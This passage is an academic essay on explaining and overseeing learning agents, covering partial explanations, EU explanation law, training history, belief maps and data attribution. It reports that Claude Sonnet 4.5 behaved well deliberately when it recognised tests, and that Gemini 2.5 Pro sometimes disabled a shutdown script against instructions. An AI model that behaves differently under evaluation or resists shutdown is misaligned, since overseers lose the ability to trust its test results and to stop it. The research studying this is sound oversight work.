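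Robbins argues that an explanation helps only people who already know which considerations are acceptable. Such people could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would have no need for machine learning. He concludes that decisions that require an explanation should not be given to opaque systems. Buijsman replied persuasively in 2023 that people can tell whether someone drives well, and for the right reasons, even though they can't write down a full set of rules for driving.

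Robbins's main point is useful for overseeing agents, which may take thousands of harmless actions for every dangerous one. Overseers could save their effort for the dangerous actions if they knew in advance which ones were dangerous.

An agent's good record is weak evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a CoinRun agent gets the coin in 3,000 randomly generated levels without failing. That would give 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one in a thousand levels of that kind. But if the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, the result gives no information about levels where the coin is somewhere else, and testing another ten million levels of the same kind wouldn't help.

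A reliabilist can answer that expert knowledge is part of reliability, and that an expert would have objected that the coin never moved during training. This is a good answer, but the expert's objection is itself a partial explanation, because it concerns what the agent could have learned from its training. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* adds that people responsible for a system can't simply assume its results are correct. They have to assess whether it deserves their trust, and a past success rate is a weak basis for that assessment when the agent is in a new environment.

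Buijsman's 2026 paper argues that even people who care only about results should want explanations. Accurate systems don't always lead to better decisions, partly because people rely on them too much or too little. Explanations can also help people correct mistakes. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the shape and colour made the cause easy to guess, but the causes of many other mistakes are harder to guess. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that a person can't be responsible for a decision based on an AI system's output unless they have an explanation available.

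Buijsman proposes using opaque systems only in supporting roles, so that a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. That could work well for a bank, but it is harder to apply to an agent that acts by itself many times a minute, because often no person makes the final decision.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Some researchers who study the internals of networks have also stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team explained that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks after being disappointed with its own and others' progress. The team now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which have clear results and stand in for the real goal. It still considers complete reverse engineering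 a reasonable bet for some researchers.

The team's main example comes from another AI company, Anthropic. In Anthropic's existing tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it deliberately behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the network's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction in that activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the 0% rate was misleading.

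The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the 8% does not measure how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. Google DeepMind also warns that it is hard to tell whether a change in behaviour comes from removing the model's awareness of the test or from a side effect of the edit. Many other edits stopped the model from mentioning being in a test without bringing out the bad behaviour, so the result depended on which edit the researchers chose.

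In another case, Google DeepMind's researchers studied a model's behaviour without needing to look inside the network. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion about two conflicting instructions. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

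This one-sentence explanation led to a correct prediction, and it is enough to fix the prompt. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model would resist a shutdown for some other reason in a different situation.

Google DeepMind accepts that proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on such cases and still miss strategic deception. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more generally to judging interpretability tools by their effect on a chosen measure.

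But researchers with more ambitious aims also have to choose measures. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. The team measured progress mainly by how accurately these parts reproduced the original activity, and later concluded that it had learned little from this about whether the tools were useful. It also predicted that classifiers built from these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but its tests showed that this was mostly false.

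### What European law requires

European law already gives people a right to a partial explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The assessment firm told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the information it provided suggested that she was creditworthy.

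The Court held that the firm had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how it had reached the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail would not meet this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. A system's complexity does not excuse a firm from this duty.

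The explanation can therefore be partial, but what it includes has to be faithful. The standard is designed to let people respond to a decision and contest it. "With a higher income, you would have got the contract" may be enough for that, but it wouldn't help a regulator predict how the system will treat people with unusual finances.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has broader rules for high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, override its output and stop it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires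 a complete explanation. Under the Act as passed, they were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

A legal right to an explanation may achieve little if the firm giving the explanation doesn't want to be understood, as the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg argued in a talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog. A lender that rejects an applicant has little motive to reveal what would have changed the result. Common methods often give very different explanations of the same prediction, so the lender can pick one that is faithful by some definition but hides what matters.

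### Choosing the part that matters

An honest overseer can make the same omission by accident. A partial explanation is good enough only if the parts it leaves out don't matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that without examining them. Someone who read about the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found could easily have concluded that the agent was looking for coins, because their report didn't cover what happens when the coin moves.

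*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) reports that the philosopher Wesley Salmon thought Railton's ideal text could provide an objective standard of relevance. Perhaps it could in principle, but nobody has the ideal text for a capable agent, so an overseer can't consult it to decide what to leave out.

The selection problem also affects the more modest aims of interpretability researchers. The summary of Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to get by if other techniques fill the gaps. This is plausible if the missed concepts are fairly random, but the 90% could be falsely reassuring if they include the ones the model uses when it deceives its overseers.

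Defenders of partial explanations can reply that people can find out that a factor makes little difference without understanding it. Koch and colleagues moved the coin and saw the agent still run to the right, without knowing how the network processed coins. Such tests can't prove that a factor never matters, because ruling out every exception can be infeasible, as Simas showed, but overseers rarely need that proof.

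Combining explanations with tests is a better reply, because each can make up for weaknesses in the other. There are endless ways to alter a CoinRun level, and a tester who picks them at random may never move the coin. Someone who knows that the coin stayed in one place throughout training has a good reason to move it first, though they still have to run the test to find out what the agent will do. Tests may need help as well, as in the case of Sonnet 4.5. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weak evidence, and researchers may have to intervene in its internals to learn more.

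These replies suggest that a partial explanation is enough when the overseer has a definite question and a limit on acceptable error, and the explanation has passed tests that could have refuted it. Those tests should include changing things that never varied during training. If the agent's developer would benefit from a favourable explanation, someone independent should choose the tests.

The agent also has to stay within the conditions the tests covered, unless something reliably alerts the overseer when it leaves them. Tests will miss some faults, so people must be able to catch the resulting mistakes before they do serious harm. If a single mistake could be catastrophic and irreversible, partial explanations and ordinary tests are not enough, and an overseer would need something like the estimates of very rare failures that ARC is trying to produce.

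These conditions are much easier to meet when rejecting an agent than when approving one, because one serious fault can be enough to reject it. Once people know that a classifier identifies wolves by the snow, they don't need to know what else it does to reject it. If they learn only that it looks at the animal's ears, they still can't be sure that it ignores the snow. Similarly, an overseer can reject the CoinRun agent after discovering that it runs past coins, but needs to know more than that it dodges buzzsaws before deciding whether to approve it.

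## Whether the finished agent keeps what its training put into it

An overseer deciding whether to approve an agent may be able to examine both the finished agent and the record of its training. A simple argument implies that the record adds nothing. The weights stop changing when training ends, so anyone who has the weights, the current input and whatever the agent has stored from earlier in the episode can calculate the probability of every action.

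With θ for the weights, x for the input, m for the agent's memory and T for its training history, the claim is:

P(action | θ, x, m, T) = P(action | θ, x, m)

A bank account works in much the same way. If the bank approves a payment whenever the balance covers it, past deposits affect the decision only through the balance. Someone who knows the balance can therefore predict the decision, and a list of past deposits won't improve the prediction.

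The argument is correct for any network with fixed weights. For a language model that uses tools, the memory is the text so far, including the tools' output. But the argument concerns what someone could calculate in principle, which may be far more than an overseer can calculate in practice. To see a behaviour, the overseer would have to run the network on an input that triggers it, and often nobody has thought of that input. Theoretical work also shows that some behaviour planted in a network can be infeasible to find in the finished weights. An overseer with these limits could learn a great deal from the training history, even though someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from it about what the agent will do.

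### What the weights leave open

The weights often can't show why training produced them, because different training histories can produce the same weights. In the corridor with the coin, an estimate of 7.2 raised a table entry from 4 to 5.6. With the same learning rate, an estimate of 6 would also have raised an entry of 5.2 to 5.6, and the table stores only the resulting 5.6.

Networks keep some traces of their training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test that uses the weights of two models to tell whether they were trained from separate random starting weights. The test identified every related pair among 21 publicly available models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a fingerprint of the starting weights survives training, and that giving two models the same data in the same order does not make their fingerprints converge.

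Traces of the order of the training data can also survive. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another, with random strings in place of the names. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a name came from the first set or the last. It was right about 90% of the time on names it had not been trained on. After the model had trained for 30 more passes through all six sets shuffled together, a retrained classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that training puts no pressure on the model to lose a distinction that doesn't interfere with its performance.

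These traces might show that two agents share an origin, or that an agent learned one thing before another, but not why training produced a particular behavior.

Two agents that behave alike can respond differently to further training, because their weights, together with the training method and the new data, determine the response. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one, on text in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they later trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third network, which started from random weights and learned only by imitating the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The same thing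 happened with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

Someone with only the outputs would have missed this difference. With the weights, they could have found it by training a copy of each model on Korean and comparing the results, so the experiment doesn't contradict the redundancy argument. But they would have found it much faster if they had been told that one model had once learned Korean.

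The agent's aims raise a harder problem. When two aims fit the training equally well, as in CoinRun, an overseer needs a test that separates them. But some tests are too dangerous to run, such as giving an agent a real chance to disable its own oversight. When overseers can't run the test or read the answer from the weights, the training history may be their best evidence about which aim is more likely.

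If two descriptions of an agent's aim predict the same behaviour for every possible input, an overseer who only needs predictions can leave open which description is correct.

### Agents that keep learning

Some agents continue to learn while in use, so the redundancy argument does not apply to them as it stands. Their current weights determine their behavior only until the next update.

A single update can change an agent's preferred action in surprisingly many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in agents of the Deep Q-Network type on Atari video games. One update, using just 32 stored experiences, changed the action with the highest Q-value in about 10% of states. When asked how many updates such a change would take, more than 50 practitioners gave a median answer of 1,000. Late in training, when the agents' scores had stopped changing,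 each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

Near-ties between actions seem to contribute to the churn. If two actions have almost the same Q-value, a tiny error can reverse their order. Schaul and colleagues found much less churn with a training method that widens the gaps between Q-values. So a description of which action such an agent prefers in each state can be out of date within a few updates, while the agent's score stays the same.

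Predicting a learning agent's future behaviour requires its weights, its learning rule, any running averages its training algorithm keeps, and the experiences it will learn from. A Deep Q-Network stores many of its past experiences and trains on them again, so part of its history is also part of its present state. Once a description includes those stored experiences, the rest of the history is redundant. But no description of the present or record of the past includes the experiences still to come, so overseers have to repeat their tests as the agent learns.

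### Enriching the description of the present

In several of these cases, history seemed to matter until someone described the present more fully. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test based on this pattern, called Present Enrichment. An investigator first tries to explain the phenomenon using the current description of the system's state, then adds present facts that the description may have left out, and then checks whether knowing the order or path of past events adds anything. The investigator should consider giving history an irreducible role only if it does, and then only "at that level of description".

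Raynal and colleagues offer the proposal as a guard against exaggerated claims about history. It is conceptual, and they report no experiments. Under this proposal, if we describe the models that Lee and colleagues trained only by their outputs, history helps to predict how fast they will learn Korean, but it no longer helps once the description includes their weights. The claims that history is indispensable and that it is redundant could therefore both be right about these models, at different levels of description.

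In principle, once the weights of a fixed-weight agent are known, its training history adds nothing to predictions of its actions. In practice, an auditor may have access only to the agent's outputs, and a developer who has the weights may not be able to interpret them, so the history is useful evidence for both. The history is also still needed to explain how the weights came about.

### Two futures with the same Q-value

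*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) presents a formal result about what can be learned from an agent's Q-values after training. Yau, Russell and Hadfield wanted to explain an agent's action by the future it was meant to bring about. For example, a taxi agent might turn left to collect a passenger or to get around a wall. They use a small decision problem to argue that nobody can recover this kind of explanation from a finished agent trained in the usual way.

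The agent starts in a state where it can move up or down. Moving up takes it to an upper state, moving down takes it to a lower state, and neither move earns a reward. It then moves up or down once more, and the episode ends. In the upper state, moving up earns 2 and moving down earns 1. In the lower state, moving down earns 2 and moving up earns 1. Later rewards count in full, so the correct Q-values are:

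| State | Move up | Move down |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| Upper | 2 | 1 |
| Lower | 1 | 2 |

The agent can earn 2 by moving up twice or by moving down twice. Someone who sees only that the starting state is worth 2 can't tell which of these futures the agent has learned to expect. Yau and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations of this kind are impossible whenever a problem has more than one optimal policy. The example also counts against training a program to predict an agent's future from the futures of earlier agents with similar Q-values, since agents with equal Q-values can have different futures.

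### A record made while the agent learns

Their solution is to record the missing information during training, in what they call a belief map. For each pair of state and action, the map lists every pair that could come up from then on, with the number of times the agent should expect to visit it. Later visits count for less, just as later rewards do. After every step, the map changes by a rule modelled on Q-learning:

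H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × (1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a\*) − H(s, a))

H(s, a) is the map for taking action a in state s, and 1(s, a) is a map with a one for that pair and zeros elsewhere. The next state is s′, and a\* is the action with the highest Q-value there. The rule is the Q-learning rule with the reward replaced by a count of the visit.

In the small decision problem, moving up and moving down from the start both have a Q-value of 2, but their finished maps are different. The map for moving up has a one for that move and a one for moving up from the upper state. The map for moving down has a one for that move and a one for moving down from the lower state.

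Yau and colleagues prove that the maps always agree with the Q-values. If one multiplies each count in a map by the reward for that pair and adds up the results, the sum is the Q-value. The proof is by induction on the number of updates. At the beginning, all the counts and all the Q-values are zero, so they agree. Now suppose they agree before some update. Write R for the list of rewards and H · R for the sum of counts times rewards. Applying this sum to the updated map gives:

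new H(s, a) · R = (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, a\*))

The single visit in 1(s, a) contributes the reward r. The older maps contribute the older Q-values, because the maps and Q-values agreed before the update. The right-hand side is exactly what Q-learning stores as the new Q-value, so the map and the Q-value still agree.

With α at 0.5 and a reward of 2, the first time the agent moves up from the upper state, the count for that move rises from 0 to 0.5 and the Q-value rises from 0 to 1. The second time, they rise to 0.75 and 1.5. Each time, the Q-value equals the count multiplied by the reward. The agreement therefore holds throughout training, not just at the end, but the proof requires a reward that depends only on the state and action.

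One test used a simplified game of blackjack, where the player repeatedly chooses to take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"), and loses by going over 21 ("bust"). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of stored experiences. Each held cards worth 7 while the dealer showed a 5. The second agent's belief map gave too much weight to going bust after a hit, which explained why it tended to stick too early. Playing many games with the agent would have revealed this habit, but not that it had learned from the wrong odds, because those games would have used the real ones.

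The guarantee does not hold in deep reinforcement learning. Neural networks start with random weights, so the map and the Q-values disagree before the first update. Even if they agreed at first, later updates would break the agreement. Each network's weights are shared across states, so adjusting them for one state also changes the outputs for others, and the map network and the Q-value network would change those outputs differently.

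Yau and colleagues trained a second network to produce the map anyway. On a small taxi game, its maps were fuzzier than those from the table but suggested similar intentions. They warn that a wrong map could lead someone to correct an agent that had no fault. They also say the method works best on problems small enough for a table. An agent that takes pictures as input would need a map with an entry for every combination of picture and action, unless someone first grouped the pictures.

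### How far the theorem reaches

The example shows that a single Q-value is ambiguous. That doesn't support a conclusion as broad as "no post-hoc explanation", because an overseer of a finished agent usually has much more information. With the whole table and the rules of the game, the overseer can see that if the agent moves up at the start, it will reach the upper state, move up again and earn 2. Only the first move remains unknown, and the overseer can predict it from the agent's code if the code breaks ties in a fixed order. If ties are broken at random, the agent has no single future that an explanation could reveal.

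In another respect, the theorem is narrower than it needs to be, because a Q-value can fail to show which future rewards an agent expects even when there is no tie. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down to four coins worth 1 point each. Because later rewards count for less, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Neither number shows whether the drone will get one large reward or several small ones.

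Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of the next several rewards separately, with little loss of performance. Retraining can therefore add this breakdown of predicted rewards to an agent that was trained without it. However, it produces a new network that partly imitates the old one, so the breakdown describes the new agent and may not be true of the original.

Sometimes the values alone reveal where an action leads. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the equation behind Q-learning to give the value of the next state:

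V(s′) = (Q(s, a) − r) / γ

If there is no randomness, the rewards are known and every state has a different value, one can identify the next state by looking up which state has the value the equation gives. Adamczyk tested the method on small problems and identified every next state correctly when the values were precise enough. In the decision problem with rewards of 2 and 1, the equation gives 2 for the state after moving up, but all three states have that value, so the method can't identify which one comes next. A second set of values, from an agent trained in the same environment with different rewards, could narrow the possibilities, because the true next state must fit both sets.

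With access to the environment, one can find out much more. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses a finished policy's experience in its environment to learn what will probably happen one step after an action, two steps after it, and so on. The method requires no knowledge of how the policy works, and it can compare the agent's choice with one the agent rejected. It answers, post hoc, nearly the same question that Yau and colleagues asked, and it doesn't contradict their theorem because it uses much more than the Q-values.

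For capable agents, even the environment may be unnecessary. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept a goal as an input. They prove that if such an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals with several steps, its policy determines an approximate model of its environment. Their method sets the agent a series of either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. A competent agent tends to choose the option with the better chance of success, so its choices reveal how likely it is that an action will lead to a given state. If the true probability is P, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

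√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ is the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If the event has an even chance of happening, the goals have up to 201 steps and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.05. For the same event and goals, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is only a quarter as likely to succeed as the best possible one.

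Richens and colleagues also prove that we can't learn anything useful about these probabilities from an agent that is only known to be good at goals it can reach in one step. Their main result assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops both assumptions, though random behaviour makes the recovered model less accurate. The method still can't be used on an agent that learned a single task and has no input for goals, such as the CoinRun agent.

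None of these methods covers the mistaken blackjack player. The method of Ruggeri and colleagues would recover the real odds, and Richens and colleagues assume a competent agent. The equation Adamczyk uses assumes no randomness, but in a game of chance a Q-value is only an average over possible outcomes. Suppose a hit can lead to a bust worth −1, a strong hand worth 0.5 or a middling hand worth 0, and the Q-value for hitting is −0.1. In training, the agent may have seen 10% busts and no strong hands, or 20% busts and 20% strong hands. Both give −0.1, and only the training data or a record made from it would show which mix the agent saw.

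The theorem therefore matters most when an agent's experience misrepresented its environment. Overseers have a practical reason to care about this case, since the agent is likely to be making mistakes. But they may not need the record to notice or even correct them, since they could compare the agent's Q-values with the results of real games.

### Whether the agent expected anything

Yau and colleagues describe their maps as showing what an agent believes and intends, but the agent never uses its belief map. It chooses moves by comparing Q-values, so deleting the map would not change its moves. Nothing in an agent that consists only of a table represents a future state, so it is doubtful that the finished agent has lost its expectation of one future or the other, because it may never have had one.

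Yau and colleagues also describe the map more carefully, as a sum of past events weighted by their importance in learning the Q-values. It shows where a Q-value came from, as a list of deposits shows where a bank balance came from. This information concerns the agent's history, so it belongs in a historically complete explanation, but leaving it out doesn't make an account of the agent's present mechanism incomplete.

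A deep network, however, might represent likely future states in its internal activity before it produces a Q-value, and use them to choose its action. It would then make sense to say that the agent expected one future rather than another, and researchers could look for that expectation after training. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the network's output values.

### Agents that score alike and behave differently

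Yau and colleagues caution that a belief map describes only the agent it came from, and may be wrong about another agent with similar training. Experiments with random seeds support this caution. In the best-known early one, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, 2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

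There are 126 ways to divide ten runs like this, so the p-value means less if the researchers chose a striking division after seeing the results. In any case, the experiment shows that scores vary with the seed, but not that agents with similar scores behave differently.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 18 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. Agents trained with either of the two standard algorithms earned high rewards, but policies from different seeds differed greatly. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one agent began with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third made a medium hop followed by a larger jump, all from the same starting position.

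The measure of divergence between policies was how differently they spread their probability over the possible actions. This measure can exaggerate differences, because two policies that almost always choose slightly different actions may count as very far apart. But at least some of the differences were visible in the cheetahs.

Such differences can decide whether an agent works outside its simulator. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robots learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the robot learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but was prone to fail on real hardware, where it required very precise timing. The researchers trained several policies with different seeds, added random errors to their actions and kept the one that still succeeded most often. They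 report that this test predicted real-world performance well.

Language models show similar variation. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. Its measure of "behavioral dependence" was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the accuracy reward, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the faithfulness reward. The averages for the two rewards differ by about 0.06, while the three accuracy runs span 0.18. With one run of each, a researcher could easily have misjudged the rewards' effects. Three seeds are too few to settle the size of the difference.

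These results suggest that an overseer can't rely on a high score or a readable summary of the training to identify which agent the training has produced. Someone who knew the task, the reward and the algorithm for the three cheetahs would still not know how any of them moved.

Researchers may be able to reduce this variation. Hussing and colleagues developed a training method that makes an agent act more randomly where its two critics disagree, and less randomly as they come to agree. The method reduced the divergence between seeds about a hundredfold. With well-chosen settings, the agents still earned about as much reward, though they needed more experience to learn. All three cheetahs now began with the same wide jump. If training were this consistent in general, an overseer could examine one agent and learn much more about the next one trained in the same way. On tasks with more complicated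 movements, however, making the agents behave alike reduced their performance more, and their policies often still differed considerably.

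## Whether recording the training can supply what is missing

A summary of the training often can't explain how a particular agent came about, but software can log every experience and save the network as it changes. Researchers have tried several ways of turning these records into explanations. The most direct is data attribution, in which they try to find the experiences responsible for a behaviour.

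### Leaving out some of the experiences

Tracing an agent's behavior to its training data is easiest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded play and never acts during training. To find out which recordings made the agent turn right at a junction, researchers can remove some of them, train again and see whether the new agent still turns right. But even 60 recordings have more than 10^18 possible subsets, too many to test them all.

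Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, made the search manageable by removing recordings in groups. Each recording, or trajectory, is one run of situations, actions and rewards. They used a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers and grouped trajectories with similar lists. For each group, they trained a new agent on all the other data, keeping everything else the same, including the starting weights. To explain a decision, they looked for the new agents whose actions differed most from the original agent's. Among these, they picked the one whose training data had changed least and attributed the decision to the group missing from that data.

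In a small grid world with 60 trajectories in ten groups, the method attributed an agent's move to the right from one square partly to trajectories that had never passed through that square. This is plausible because value spreads backwards from a reward, so one experience can affect the values of distant squares.

The results for Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, are less convincing. Each of the eight retrained agents chose a different action from the original in 90 to 94% of states. The game has 18 actions, so two agents choosing evenly at random would differ about 94% of the time. Retraining seems to have changed almost every decision no matter which group of data was missing, so it is hard to attribute any decision to one group. Retraining agents on all the data with different random seeds would have shown how much of the difference was unrelated to the missing group.

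Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people to choose the trajectory that best explained a move in the grid world, and their choices matched the method's 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that people misidentify the real influences in the other 30% of cases, but they did not test whether the method had identified those influences correctly. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the work and found that three of its four main claims held only partially. They could not support the fourth, that people correctly identify the trajectories behind an agent's decision.

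*Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) refines trajectory attribution by attributing actions to shorter segments, because a long trajectory can contain several different behaviours. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory attribution to agents with more than one objective.

### When the agent generates its own data

The CoinRun agent learned online, so its own actions determined much of what it saw next. Suppose an agent learns early in training to jump a wide gap. Without the experience that taught it to jump, it might not have got past the gap for a long time, and what it learned on the other side would have been different. Because removing an early experience can change the data that follows, there is no fixed dataset to remove it from.

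Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid this problem by studying one round of training at a time. PPO alternates between collecting a batch of experiences and updating the weights on that batch, so the data are fixed within a round. Each record in the batch pushes the weights in some direction. The researchers compare this push with the direction that would most increase a target, such as the probability of braking behind a slow car:

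score = sum over updates of (direction that raises the target) · (push from the record)

The dot means multiplying the two directions weight by weight and adding the results. In a network with two weights, if the target rises fastest in the direction (3, 1) and a record changes the weights by (0.2, −0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the record made braking more likely.

When the target was expected reward, the lowest-scoring records tended to be ones where the agent had misjudged its own action. In FrozenLake, the slippery grid game, these included bad moves that the training algorithm had counted as better than expected and good moves it had counted as worse. The researchers confirmed the misjudgements by playing on from the same situations many times and averaging the results. This explains well what went wrong in a round, and it suggests a remedy. When Hu and colleagues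 discarded low-scoring records, agents matched the performance of standard training in 20 to 67% fewer rounds, whereas discarding records at random made training worse. When they trained a language model to produce less toxic text, the method cut the total running time to about a quarter.

These gains show that the scores contain information about which records help learning, but a record that helps learning in its own round may harm it later. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning, so one can't read a score as the difference the record made to the finished agent.

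Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, define that difference directly. One removes a single use of a single experience, replays the rest of the training, including the new experiences that the altered agent would collect, and compares the final agents. Doing this for every experience would be far too expensive, so they estimate the result by following a small difference in the weights, Δ, through the later rounds:

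Δ after an update = A × Δ before the update + B × Δ at the start of the round

A describes how the altered weights respond to the same data, and B describes the effect of the agent collecting different data. For a network with one weight, A is 1 minus the learning rate times the curvature of the training loss. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 2, A is 0.8. Without B, ten updates shrink the difference to about 11% of its original size. If the curvature is −2, A is 1.2 and the difference grows to about six times its original size. The effect of an experience can therefore fade or grow long after the agent has used it.

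In a game about landing a spacecraft, some experiences that steadied the craft looked harmful in the short term but helped over several rounds. Scores from a single round also tended to be too high for experiences from late in an episode.

To test their estimates, Liu and colleagues removed sets of experiences, retrained for two rounds and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation between the two, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation, was 0.19 for a simulated ant and 0.22 for a simulated cheetah. An older method that ignores later rounds scored 0.06 and 0.14. The better method therefore still predicts the effects of retraining poorly, even over two rounds. It was still useful for choosing training data, and on six standard tasks it reduced the amount of play needed to match ordinary training by an average of 42.8%.

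Leaving out B hardly changed the correlations. This might mean that the agent's control over its own data matters less than expected, but two rounds give altered data little time to have an effect. The theorem that supports leaving B out also assumes a learning rate that keeps falling. The researchers consider it an open question when B becomes important.

### What it means for an experience to be responsible

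Biderman and colleagues point out that people who ask which training examples are responsible for a behaviour may be asking different questions. Some want to know what would happen if one changed or reshuffled the data and trained again, while others want to know how each example affected the model produced by a particular run. The answers can differ because data from late in training tend to have more influence on the finished model. An example that has little effect on average across many reshuffled runs may have had a large effect in a run where it came last.

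A designer usually needs to know how retraining under different conditions would change an agent's behavior. Koch and colleagues answered a question of this kind by training new CoinRun agents with a few of the coins moved. Someone investigating an accident is more likely to ask about the actual run, for example whether one corrupted batch of data made the agent unsafe.

Attribution within the actual run would probably explain little about the CoinRun agent's habit of running past the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end in all 100,000 training levels. Removing any one level would leave 99,999 with the coin in the same place, so each level would get a score near zero, although together they produced the habit. Removing half of them would probably not change it either. The absence of levels with the coin somewhere else is the important fact, and these methods can't score experiences the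 agent never had.

### Explanations drawn from the agent's own memories

Another approach is to build an agent that keeps some of its experiences and uses them. *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2022) does this with Complementary Temporal Difference Learning, which combines a deep network with a small memory. Each memory entry holds a situation and an estimate of its value, and the memory gradually fills with situations that the network is bad at evaluating. At every step, the agent finds the entry closest to its current situation and averages the stored value with the network's estimate, giving the stored value more weight when the match is closer.

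After training, the software records which memories the agent uses during a test run and the action it takes each time. Blakeman and Mareschal keep only the memories that supplied more than half of the value estimate, and only the strongest use of each. This leaves a short, ordered list of situations and actions.

They trained 12 agents on two grid worlds and 50 on a task where a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. In the examples they show, which come from the best agents, the lists contain the essential moves and leave out most of the others. One car agent produced different lists from two starting points, because it needed only one push backwards when it started closer to the goal. Untrained agents that received such lists learned faster.

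Unlike the belief maps of Yau and colleagues, these memories can affect what the agent does. In agents that choose actions by comparing values, deleting the memory could change the choice. Still, the lists are closer to instructions for the task than to an explanation of the agent's behavior. Blakeman and Mareschal distinguish recounting the key decisions from explaining the reasons for them, and offer the lists as partial explanations. The lists may also omit whatever the network found easy. A CoinRun agent of this kind might store awkward jumps but nothing that revealed its habit of running right.

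### Following an agent through its checkpoints

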